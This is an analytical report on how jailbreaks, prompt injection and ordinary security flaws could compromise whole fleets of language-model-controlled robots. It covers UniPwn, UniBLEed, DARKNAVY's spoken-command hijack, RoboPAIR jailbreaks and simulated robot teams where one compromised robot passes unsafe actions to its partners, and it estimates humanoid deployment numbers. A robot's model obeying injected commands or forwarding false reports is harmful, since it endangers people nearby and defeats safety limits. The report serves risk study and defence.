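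CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and airlines went on to cancel thousands of flights. Better signing would not have prevented the crashes, because the file came from CrowdStrike itself.

Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but its data files went to everyone at once. A robot maker could easily make the same distinction, testing new firmware for weeks while treating a changed setting or a new paragraph of instructions for the planner as harmless data. If a language model controls the robot, that paragraph might change the robot's behaviour more than the firmware does, so it needs a staged release too.

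A larger first stage is more likely to reveal a rare fault. If a fault shows up in one robot out of 500, a first stage of 100 robots has about an 18 percent chance of including an affected one, while a first stage of 1,000 has about an 86 percent chance. A maker with a few hundred robots may never have a first stage large enough to reveal such a fault, and has to rely more on testing and rollback.

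Many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. It took about ten days to bring nearly all of them back. Household robots could be harder to recover, since their owners rarely have technicians. If an update left 100,000 robots unable to connect, 50 technicians who each repaired ten a day would need 200 working days. Keeping a copy of the old software on each robot would avoid most of that work, provided the robot could start it without the cloud.

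Rollback can bring back a security flaw that the maker has since repaired. If a robot accepted any version with a valid signature, an attacker could reinstall the vulnerable one. TUF therefore numbers its signed lists, and devices reject older lists. A maker that wants to return to earlier code should issue it as a new release with a higher version number and include the security repairs. Automatic rollback to the previous copy should be available only for a short time after an update.

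### How quickly makers repaired the flaws

Central control also lets a maker fix robots that their owners would never think to update. DJI and SharkNinja both corrected permissions in the cloud, so customers did not have to install anything. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* describes a similar trade-off, in which central management and remote updates let a maker keep improving thousands of devices but also give an attacker leverage over all of them.

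DJI says the Romo repair took about two weeks, from late January to 10 February. SharkNinja acknowledged tokay0's report in March and fixed the flaw around four months later, on 20 July. Malwarebytes had already put the delay at more than six months on 17 July, which does not fit with the March date in other reports. The comparison somewhat favours DJI, because its two weeks start from the date when the company says it found the problem itself, a claim Azdoufal doubts.

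Most of SharkNinja's four months probably did not go into technical work. The fix came within a week of the researcher publishing the findings on 13 July. SharkNinja may have been preparing it for some time, but publicity seems to have mattered. Azdoufal published his discoveries while DJI was still repairing its servers. He argued that following the usual rules would probably have left the flaw open for longer, and the Shark case gives that argument some support. But early publication also tells criminals where to look, and DJI was fortunate that nobody is known to have misused the flaw. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) says DJI later promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his findings.

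Two weeks is still slow compared with an attack. Azdoufal's program took nine minutes to list 6,700 devices, and an attacker could have sent a command to each of them soon afterwards. A fast repair protects a fleet mainly when a well-meaning person finds the flaw first. Once an attack has started, the maker's best option may be to shut the service down within minutes and repair it later. That would stop the false commands, but robots that need the cloud would also stop working. A hospital would want to know in advance which of its robots could carry on safely without the cloud.

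Fixing a flaw does not always remove an attacker who has already exploited it. The Romo flaw involved messages passing through DJI's servers, so an attacker would have lost access when DJI corrected the permissions. The Shark flaw let tokay0 run commands on another vacuum. An attacker with that access might have installed software that stayed there after 20 July, and SharkNinja would then have had to find it and clean each machine. No public evidence suggests that this happened. IOActive had shown in 2018 that malicious software on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots could disable the factory reset that an owner might use to remove it.

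Many makers respond less well than DJI. After IOActive's robot tests in 2017, four of six makers replied. Two promised fixes and never made them, and one flaw was patched more than a year later. In the newer database of robot flaws, about half have a confirmed fix. A central update service helps only if the maker sends fixes through it, and the maker may stop supporting a robot years before its owner stops using it.

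### Whether a new model removes a jailbreak

The Shark permissions let one vacuum's certificate give access to others, a flaw that a maker can state exactly and the cloud service can prevent for every pair of vacuums. An engineer can test the repair by trying to reach one robot with another's certificate. The repair can still be incomplete, as DJI's first patch was when it missed some servers, but the engineers know what a complete repair would look like.

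Jailbreaks have no such rule. The maker wants the model to refuse every instruction that would lead to harm in the robot's present surroundings, and nobody can list those instructions. Developers usually respond by training the model on examples of successful attacks. This should make the same wording, and often similar wording, less likely to work, without ruling it out. In the Go2 experiments, the older PAIR attack succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, but RoboPAIR succeeded every time on both. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was not an update intended to stop RoboPAIR, but it shows how a newer model can resist one attack better and remain just as vulnerable to another.

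Testing such a repair takes more work. If 300 different attacks in a row fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the maker would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Even at that rate, an attack sent to 100,000 robots would work on about 100, or on far more if the robots tended to fail together. These tests also wouldn't cover attack methods invented later.

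When the planner runs in the cloud, the maker's engineers can add a filter that blocks a known attack for every robot within hours, as a temporary measure until a new model is ready. The filter may miss a reworded request, but it can stop thousands of people from copying one they saw online. Robots that run their models onboard would need a filter update, and those that were offline would remain vulnerable until they connected.

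Fixes also spread less easily between companies than weaknesses do. If a developer releases a better image encoder, customers who have retrained the old model must retrain and test their own versions again. Some will not do this, and the developer of an open model cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Further training may also fail to remove a hidden backdoor, as Zhou and colleagues found. The owner may then have to replace the weights with a clean copy, if one exists.

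Robots whose planner runs on a developer's online service get improvements sooner, but the robot maker has less control over them. If the developer changes the model, every connected robot may behave differently that day, even though the maker hasn't released anything. If the developer offers a fixed version of the model, the maker can avoid this by using it and testing each replacement on a small part of the fleet. But the robots then keep using a model with known jailbreaks until the tests are finished.

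In an interview with Computer Weekly, Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET recommends staged releases and rollback for models, and tests in which people deliberately attack them. He also wants emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits to stay outside the model's control. The AI "should never decide whether fundamental safety rules apply", he says. ESET sells security products, but following this advice does not require buying them, and it makes sense when nobody can promise that an update has removed every jailbreak.

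The ordinary update service must also be unable to change those limits. If the collision software comes in the same file as the model and under the same signature, a thief with the signing key can replace both. A maker could put the speed and force limits in a separate controller that accepts changes only with a different key, or only when a technician is standing next to the robot. The maker could then no longer correct a mistake in those limits across the whole fleet overnight. That trade-off may not be worthwhile for a vacuum cleaner, but it looks reasonable for a humanoid strong enough to break a person's arm.

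## Whether a compromise can pass from robot to robot

A robot maker can shut down its cloud service if it finds an intruder there, but that would not stop a compromise that robots pass directly to one another, by radio or in the messages they exchange while they work. The attacker would need to reach only one robot, and the compromise could then spread to machines that never go online. Researchers have demonstrated single steps of this spread on Unitree's robots and longer chains in simulated teams of robots.

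### UniPwn and a key that every robot shared

Many new robots let their owner enter a Wi-Fi password from a phone over a short-range Bluetooth connection. In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre, who had also found the Go1's remote-access service, published a flaw in this setup step and named it UniPwn. It affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, explains that the dogs and humanoids shared the flaw because their firmware comes from one codebase.

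The robots encrypted the setup connection, but they all used the same keys, which Makris had published that July. Anyone with the keys could pass the robot's identity check. The robot would then use full administrator rights to run commands hidden among the Wi-Fi details.

Each of these robots has a Bluetooth radio, so a hijacked one could in principle hijack others nearby. IEEE RAS quotes a warning from the people who found the flaw that it could allow "a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". A botnet is a group of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. The demonstration code the finders published only restarts a robot, and IEEE RAS does not report a test in which one robot infected another.

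The people who found the flaw called it "wormable", meaning that it could spread by itself. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), another public record of the flaw, seems to contradict them by marking it as not automatable. The two labels probably describe different situations. Automating the attack against distant targets is hard because an attacker cannot search the internet for robots within Bluetooth range, but a hijacked robot parked beside ten others is already within range of them.

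The researchers who found UniPwn had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the public disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. UniPwn needed no internet connection, so Unitree could not block it centrally, and each robot stayed vulnerable until it received new firmware. Makris also warned that an attacker could prevent the repair by disabling firmware updates on a hijacked robot. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn Bluetooth off and keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network.

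### UniBLEed and its dependence on the cloud

Eleven months later, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid costing about $20,000. This attack also starts over Bluetooth, but the robots did not share a key. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) and *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describe three main steps in the attack.

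1. A nearby device asked the robot for an encrypted copy of its key. The robot supplied it without requiring the devices to pair.
2. Unitree's cloud service decrypted the copy for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that account owned the robot.
3. The key opened the robot's Wi-Fi setup, where a memory error gave the attacker administrator rights on the computer that controls its walking.

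An attacker with those rights could watch through the cameras, alter the robot's movements or turn off its collision detection. The hijacked robot could also attack the next G1 within range, "and so on indefinitely", as Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) puts it. Laflamme's test with two robots in one room is good evidence that one G1 can compromise another, but a chain would require the second robot to compromise a third, and so on through machines with different firmware, settings and distances between them. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the attack's complexity as high, so some attempts might fail even at close range.

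UniBLEed was easier to stop than UniPwn because each new victim required another request to Unitree's cloud servers. Between 1 July and 6 August 2026, Unitree began checking that the account owned the robot, and Laflamme confirmed that this broke the attack as he had demonstrated it. Owners did not have to install anything, as with the DJI and Shark vacuums. Unitree paid Laflamme $5,000, and he praised the company's cooperation, a marked change from how it had treated Makris and Finisterre.

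Even after the repair, an attacker can still use the route with an account already linked to the target robot or with a key obtained earlier. If a warehouse links all its G1s to one account, someone who steals that account might still be able to spread the attack among them. The memory error was in the robot's own firmware, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not verify that any release had fixed it.

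### The spoken command in Shanghai

The closest case to a jailbreak that spreads occurred in late 2025 at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Qu and Xu, of the security firm DARKNAVY, took control of a Unitree humanoid with a spoken command. According to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, that robot then used short-range wireless signals to infect a second robot that was not connected to any network. Villpress' *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that the hijacked humanoid also walked forward and hit a mannequin on the stage.

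The spoken step exploited the language model of the first robot, which was online. The command worked through the AI agent that interprets the owner's speech, as in the prompt injection that Qu and colleagues described in their talk that December.

The wireless step almost certainly exploited an ordinary security flaw rather than a jailbreak. In the same talk, the team discussed its attacks over Bluetooth and other short-range radio separately from the jailbreak. heise's *39C3* reports that the G1 uses ChatGPT to interpret voice commands. If the second humanoid did too, it had no working language model to jailbreak while it was offline.

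The accounts of GEEKCon do not name the radio flaw, so it is unclear whether the compromise could have spread to a third robot. One candidate is the G1's handheld remote control. DARKNAVY found that the remote's radio link had no encryption and only weak authentication, and used this to steer other people's robots. Unitree replied that it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware. Steering a robot does not require installing software on it, so a humanoid hijacked this way might punch a mannequin without being able to infect another robot. A flaw like UniPwn, which lets an attacker run code on the robot, could have allowed the compromise to spread further.

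Better training of the language model might have stopped the spoken command, but it would not have protected the second robot. An attacker standing nearby could also have started the attack over the radio, without a spoken command. In Yicai's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

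A compromise could conceivably spread from robot to robot through jailbreaks alone. DARKNAVY gained control of the robot's loudspeaker, so a hijacked humanoid might say the same sentence to the next one. The team does not mention trying this in its summary of the work. The compromise would spread only between robots that were within earshot and listening for commands from strangers, and people in the room would hear the sentence too.

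### Harmful messages in robot teams

Robots that work together may already exchange messages in ordinary language, which gives an attacker a less noticeable way to spread a compromise. *SoK*, the 2026 survey by Gong and colleagues, cites experiments by Zhen Huang's team at China's National University of Defense Technology as evidence that one compromised robot can pass harmful intent to its partners. The experiments took place entirely in simulation.

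*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* reports the first set, in which each robot planned with its own language model and the attacker could talk to only one robot. In one scenario, the robots patrolled a warehouse and had to stay in their assigned zones. In another, they worked in a hospital and were not supposed to film private areas. In a third, they escorted a robot carrying hazardous cargo. A follow-up, *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives the team sizes as six, three and five robot dogs, respectively.

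The first experiments produced 832 unsafe events. The robot that the attacker spoke to triggered 320 of them directly, and messages that other robots forwarded triggered the remaining 512, or 61.5 percent. In 86 events, the harmful influence had passed through at least five robot-to-robot messages. The fastest attack compromised the whole team in an average of three rounds of interaction.

A model that refuses harmful requests well can still pass on a harmful message. GPT-5.1 scored perfectly when the researchers tested its resistance to unsafe requests, but in the warehouse it scored 0.62 for infectiousness on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.69 for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The scale gives extra weight to influence that travels through several robots, so 0.62 doesn't mean 62 percent of the team was compromised.

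A good explanation in the follow-up is that a robot's planner may refuse a stranger who tells it to enter a forbidden zone, but accept a partner robot's report that the zone is now clear. The robot receiving the report has been misinformed rather than jailbroken in the usual sense. Training it to recognise malicious requests would help little, because it never receives one.

Huang and colleagues also compared ways of organising a robot team. In one, a central planner drafts a plan and the robots then settle the details by messaging each other. In another, the robots report only to the central planner, which revises the plan and assigns the work. The table shows the average number of forbidden acts, out of nine possible, that the attack caused during a warehouse patrol by six robot dogs and three drones. An outsider spoke to one robot, and every robot's instructions included safety rules.

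| Planner model | Robots message each other | Robots report only to the central planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.8 | 0.6 |

Removing the direct messages made a much larger difference than changing the model. However, a central planner is also a shared component, and the attacker in these experiments could not compromise it. Central planning also helped less when the attacker already controlled a robot inside the team. The attack then caused 4.6 of eight possible forbidden acts in the centrally planned GPT-3.5-Turbo team, but still fewer than one with each of the other two models.

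Tasks that required physical evidence were harder to subvert. A robot that has to check something itself has less reason to rely on a partner's report. In another scenario, eight robot dogs inspected items before handing them over. When the dogs used GPT-4o and a central planner, an outsider caused an average of 0.2 out of 12 possible violations.

Some of what these studies count as spread depends on a persistent attacker. In the follow-up, when an outsider attacked, slightly less than half of all interactions were messages inside the team, and the rest were the outsider's own prompts to the first robot. True robot-to-robot spread would continue after the attacker left. The chains of five messages suggest that this can happen, but the experiments do not measure how far a single prompt would spread.

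Huang and colleagues tested a defence that labels a message as unverified unless some evidence supports it. Across six combinations of team design and attacker access, the average rate of violations fell from 70.0 to 36.6 percent. They tested only one model, with three runs of each combination, so the exact reduction is uncertain. Such defences can also make agents worse at cooperating. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which studies software agents, cites earlier work in which measures that slowed the spread of malicious instructions had this effect.

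Huang and colleagues leave tests on larger teams of real robots to future work. Real robots would add faulty sensors, lost messages and human intervention, any of which could stop a compromise from spreading or make a false report harder to check. Even a very infectious message would normally stay within the team, because a patrol robot in one company's warehouse does not need reports from a robot in another's.

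### When spread continues and when it dies out

Whether one robot can compromise another is a different question from whether an outbreak will grow. Epidemiologists use the average number of new infections that each case causes, and the same idea works for robots. With some simplification,

R = n × v × p

Here n is the number of other robots that a compromised robot can reach while it stays compromised, v is the share of them that are still vulnerable, and p is the chance that an attack on a vulnerable robot succeeds. If R is above 1, each generation of compromised robots tends to be larger than the last. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) robots, including the first. That average is two robots at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9.

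The following table compares three places. All the values are assumptions, chosen only to show how much density matters. Each home is within radio range of ten others. One household in 200 owns the robot in the scattered case, and one in two does in the block of flats.

| Assumed value | Warehouse charging bay | Scattered ownership | Block of flats with many robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other robots of the same kind within range (n) | 20 | 0.05 | 5 |
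| Share still vulnerable (v) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds (p) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New compromises per robot (R) | 8 | 0.02 | 2 |

In the charging bay, one hijacked robot would compromise about eight others, and the attack would soon reach most of the rest. With scattered ownership, an attacker who had already compromised 1,000 robots by other means would gain only about 20 more through spread. The flats have the same radio range and the same flaw as the scattered homes, but R is 100 times higher because far more households own the robot. A flaw that cannot spread widely among homes today might therefore spread widely if humanoids became common.

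Doubling a robot's radio range roughly quadruples the number of other robots within reach if they are evenly spaced on an open floor. Walls and people reduce that number. A robot that travels through a building can come within range of many more machines in a day than one that stays in a kitchen.

Patching lowers v. R would fall below 1 in the charging bay if fewer than 10 percent of the robots were vulnerable, and in the flats if fewer than 40 percent were. A maker that patched half its robots would slow both outbreaks but stop neither. If the flaw is in the hardware, as Unitree said of the G1's remote control, owners can't patch it and have to reduce n instead, by switching off a radio or keeping robots apart.

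Repairing a cloud service can lower p for every robot at once, as Unitree's ownership check did for UniBLEed. Even a partial defence, like the one in the team experiments, could keep a false report from spreading widely. If each misled robot misled 1.5 others on average, halving that number to 0.75 would usually make the report die out.

The formula describes the start of an outbreak, when most robots within reach are still uncompromised. In a closed group, the outbreak cannot keep growing at the same rate. If the charging bay holds 40 robots and 32 are vulnerable, the outbreak ends at 32 unless it reaches another site. Suppose one compromised robot in 40 moves to a different warehouse each month, for repair or to cover a busy season, and each arrival starts a new outbreak. A site with 32 compromised robots would then infect 0.8 other sites a month. If operators cleaned their robots within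 a month, the spread between warehouses would die out. If they took two months, each site would infect 1.6 others and the spread would grow.

Companies that rent out humanoids for events may face a higher risk of a compromise spreading between robots than warehouses or homes do. Their robots could stand close together in a depot, spend a few days beside other companies' machines at a trade fair, and then return to the depot.

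## How many robots are deployed, and how many could fail together

Shipment figures set an upper limit on how many humanoids an attacker could control at once, but the real number is probably much lower. A shipped robot may still be in its box, and an installed one may only perform for visitors. Some working robots have no internet connection, and some connected ones follow a fixed program or a human operator instead of a language-based model. Market researchers publish fairly good figures for shipments and less reliable ones for how many robots do useful work. They don't count how many are connected or language-controlled, so anyone estimating how many could fail together has to make assumptions about both.

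### Shipments of humanoids

Makers shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026). Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) quotes a higher Bank of America estimate of 18,000, up from 2,500 in 2024.

Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint Research (2026) both counted humanoid robots for the first half of 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's figures. Counterpoint has since counted the third quarter, and a Russian news article, Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), gives the makers' shares.

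| Period | Counted by | All humanoids | AGIBOT | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | over 13,000 | over 5,000 | over 5,000 |
| January to June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| January to June 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| July to September 2026 | Counterpoint | over 16,000 | about 4,600 | about 4,200 |

The makers' numbers in the last row are calculated from market shares of 28.8 and 26.1 percent. In Smart Analytics Global's count, Chinese makers accounted for more than 97 percent of shipments and Chinese customers for more than 85 percent of demand.

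Counterpoint's total for the first half is about 15 percent higher than Smart Analytics Global's, and so is its figure for AGIBOT. According to an article on Counterpoint Research's site, both firms rank the same five makers in the same order and give Unitree exactly 31 percent. If one firm had missed a few makers, the shares would probably differ more. A more likely explanation is a difference that affects every maker, such as when each firm counts a robot as shipped.

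Whether a count includes robots that a maker keeps for itself matters more for some companies than for others. By Omdia's count, Tesla shipped a few hundred humanoids at most in 2025, and the six leading brands were all Chinese, as the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports. Counterpoint placed Tesla in its top five with nearly 5 percent of the market, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Five percent of the total in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* would be about 800 robots. Tesla had not begun delivering its Optimus humanoid to outside customers, so Counterpoint presumably included robots in Tesla's own buildings. Those robots are not sales, but an intruder in Tesla's systems could still reach them.

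Analysts must also decide what counts as a humanoid. Galbot, third in both firms' rankings, sells a two-armed machine on wheels, which a stricter definition would exclude. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a much higher total than either firm's, from a Chinese industry alliance. The alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, about a third more than Counterpoint counted worldwide. It has an interest in reporting a large number, but it may also know of small makers that foreign analysts miss.

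AGIBOT's own figures fit the lower counts. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) says the company had produced 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. Omdia's figure for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the next nine months add up to a little over 19,000. The agreement is reassuring, but the analysts may have got some of their numbers from AGIBOT.

The five largest makers supplied about 85 percent of humanoids in the third quarter, almost the same as in the first half. The market still became less concentrated, because UBTECH's share rose from 4.4 to 19.8 percent while AGIBOT's fell from 43 to 28.8 percent. The chance that two newly shipped robots, picked at random, come from the same maker is roughly the sum of the squared market shares, and it fell from about 29 to about 20 percent. An intruder in one maker's service could therefore expect to reach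 a smaller share of the newest robots, though not necessarily a smaller number.

Trade rules may divide the world's humanoids further. TechRepublic reports that recent US restrictions generally stop new foreign-made advanced robots from getting the radio authorisation they need for sale, but don't affect models that already had it. If the rules last, American and Chinese customers will increasingly depend on different companies' cloud services, though some of those companies may still use the same base model.

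### What the robots do

Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global disagree much more about what humanoids do than about how many there are. Counterpoint says more than 60 percent of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, 19 percent to services such as guiding visitors, 13 percent to manufacturing, and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent. Both could be right if Smart Analytics Global counts robots rented out for entertainment, such as dancing at parties, as commercial.

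By Counterpoint's shares, about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, says the projects there are still mainly experimental. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated in comments to Bloomberg that customers had installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that the number actually working was in the low thousands. He said customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats his account.

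Unitree's share prospectus is firmer evidence, because a company can face penalties for misleading investors in one. Interesting Engineering reports that at least 70 percent of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 went to universities and research institutions. About 9 percent, or roughly 500 robots, went into industrial use.

Robots that do little useful work can still matter to the forecast. AGIBOT may have nearly 1,000 humanoids serving and accompanying visitors in Chimelong's theme parks in China by the end of 2026. A count of factory labour would exclude them, but they resemble the fleet in the forecast more than a similar number of robots in separate university laboratories would, because they share a maker and an operator and are used among crowds.

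### Factories

Figure's deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is among the best-documented cases of a humanoid doing a factory job. Over eleven months, the robot loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures and helped build more than 30,000 cars. It worked ten-hour shifts Monday to Friday and logged more than 1,250 operating hours, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*. That is about 125 full shifts, or roughly half the weekdays in eleven months. Figure supplied these numbers, and Interesting Engineering notes that BMW has not disputed them.

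The project shows that a humanoid can do repetitive work on an active production line, but it was a pilot at one plant. Figure has since retired that model, the Figure 02, and given its successor a different job there. By April 2026, Figure had built more than 350 Figure 03 robots but had not said how many worked for customers.

Agility Robotics makes a humanoid called Digit, and its customers include the logistics company GXO and a Toyota plant in Canada. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites. Interesting Engineering's best estimate is that about 75 Digits were in service. Each would then have averaged about 870 hours, or about 22 40-hour weeks.

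Agility's stock market filing suggests a smaller business than its nine sites might imply. Nexithon Technologies, which analysed the filing, describes the sites as "committed" facilities and found three robots at Agility's flagship customer. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, with no robot sales. A customer can commit to using robots at a site well before many of them work there, so the number of sites is a poor guide to fleet size.

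Tesla's robots did even less production work. On 28 January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way" and that its main purpose was learning. Yet Humanoid.guide found claims circulating that Tesla had passed 50,000 Optimus robots and that over a thousand worked on its production lines. Neither claim came from Tesla, which had never published a production count. Using these claims to estimate fleet risk could greatly overstate it, because the robots may not exist.

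### Homes

The best-known humanoid for homes is NEO, from 1X. The company has more than 10,000 pre-orders and opened a factory in May 2026 that could make about 10,000 robots a year. Interesting Engineering could not verify how many had reached customers. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes hands that can sense touch and control their force, but says NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

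Human operators provide some of the missing ability. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that NEO was on sale for $20,000 but worked under the control of a person in a virtual-reality headset. While a person is steering the robot, a jailbreak of its language model can do less. But the robot must be online, and the operator's account becomes valuable to a thief. A remotely operated robot can therefore count as connected without counting as language-controlled.

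Smart Analytics Global does not expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a meaningful mass market within five years. Robot vacuums already have a mass market. In one day, the researcher tokay0 observed 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in a single Amazon cloud region, about 40 times the number of humanoids Counterpoint counted in nine months.

### Warehouses

Amazon's fleet is far larger than any humanoid maker's. The company announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and had robots working in more than 300 facilities. Most of these robots look nothing like people, and many are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves or packages.

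Amazon also introduced DeepFleet, a foundation model that coordinates the robots' routes, and expected it to cut their travel time by 10 percent. DeepFleet learns from data on where robots are, where they are going and how they affect one another's progress. Nothing in Amazon's descriptions suggests that warehouse staff instruct the model in words.

A fleet like this meets the forecast's conditions on numbers and on sharing a model much better than any humanoid fleet does, but there is probably nothing in it to jailbreak. An intruder in the routing service could still send false routes to the machines over a shared channel. This might block a warehouse even if each machine's own sensors prevented a collision.

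Amazon has also started to use a different kind of model. In December 2026 HumanoidMegaHub reported that a new Amazon "robot brain" with 62 billion parameters was running on 500 robots. Even if that model accepts spoken instructions, it controls only about one in 2,000 of Amazon's deployed robots.

### Production plans beside past targets

According to Electrek, Musk predicted in January 2025 that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Tesla's target for its own factories was 5,000. By the middle of that year, it had reportedly built a few hundred. In April 2026, Musk said production at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, would begin in late July or August. It had not started by the July earnings call, and in its second-quarter update Tesla said only that production would begin later in the year.

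Production began that autumn. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla had installed most of a line capable of making a million robots a year. Musk said it might take a year or longer to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) adds that the hands, durability and AI all needed more work, and that Tesla wanted 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect training data. The company set no number for its early output (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). Musk's latest date for large-scale production is around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

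The Chinese makers have come much closer to their targets. The following table uses Counterpoint's shares to estimate the output of Unitree and UBTECH over the first nine months of 2026.

| Maker | Target or capacity | Result so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5,000 for its own factories in 2025 | A few hundred by mid-2025 | Outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| Unitree | 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026 | About 11,000 in nine months | Complete the 2026 target |
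| UBTECH | 2,000 to 3,000 Walker S robots in 2026, later raised to 5,000 | About 4,100 humanoids of all types in nine months | Capacity for 10,000 a year in 2027 |
| Agility | Factory designed for up to 10,000 a year | Perhaps 40 to 150 in service by mid-2026 | An order for 1,000, shipping in 2027 |

Deliveries are better evidence of deployment than orders, and orders are better evidence than capacity figures. Agility's $300 million order comes from a single customer that has other ties to the company. Part of UBTECH's recent growth came from a new line of lifelike robots that interact with visitors, so its total does not show that it will meet the Walker S target.

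Tesla's record is a reason to discount its plan but not to ignore it, because a single successful factory could change the fleet forecast faster than the whole industry has so far. A line running at the full rate would build more humanoids in two weeks than Counterpoint counted worldwide in nine months. Those humanoids would probably also be more alike than today's robots, which come from many makers.

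Outside forecasts can be too low. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach about 28,000 in 2026. If Chinese customers kept the 85 percent share they had in the first half of the year, they had already received about 32,000 by the end of September. Morgan Stanley may define a sale more narrowly, but its forecast does not look exaggerated.

Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 and more than 100,000 humanoids installed in total by 2027. Smart Analytics Global forecasts nearly 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030, which would require growth of about 70 percent a year. If growth held steady at that rate, makers would have shipped around 350,000 humanoids in total by the end of 2028 and more than a million by the end of 2030. The forecast's condition on the number of robots could then be met within a few years,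 without the billions of robots that some banks imagine by mid-century.

### How many robots share one exposure

The count that matters most for a mass jailbreak is the number of robots that are online, accept language instructions and run the same version of a model. A simple estimate starts with the 8,400 humanoids that AGIBOT shipped in the first half of 2026, by Smart Analytics Global's count, and multiplies them by three shares:

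8,400 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2,016

The estimate assumes that 80 percent of the robots are connected, that a language-based model controls half of the connected ones, and that 60 percent of those run the same version. These shares are not measurements, and AGIBOT has not confirmed any of them. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on them.

| Assumptions | Connected | Language-controlled | On one version | Robots exposed |
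|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 50% | 60% | 2,016 |
| Few use language-based control | 80% | 10% | 60% | 403 |
| Many versions in use | 80% | 50% | 20% | 672 |
| All three shares low | 50% | 10% | 20% | 84 |
| All three shares high | 95% | 90% | 90% | 6,464 |

The highest result is 77 times the lowest, so the arithmetic is more useful for deciding what to ask robot makers than for predicting the number of victims. The share of robots under language-based control may be the most doubtful input, because robots that perform on stage often follow fixed routines and people often steer the ones that collect training data. Musk argues that many impressive humanoid demonstrations are scripted. He is talking about his competitors, but the large share of entertainment robots in Counterpoint's count gives his claim some support.

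The share on one version could also be lower than 60 percent, because AGIBOT sells three product lines and several variants of one small model. The share would also change during an update. If a maker updated a tenth of its robots at a time, the largest group on one version would shrink to about half the fleet midway through, then grow again as the remaining robots were updated. A slow release therefore limits the number of identical robots for a while, but it leaves some of them with old flaws.

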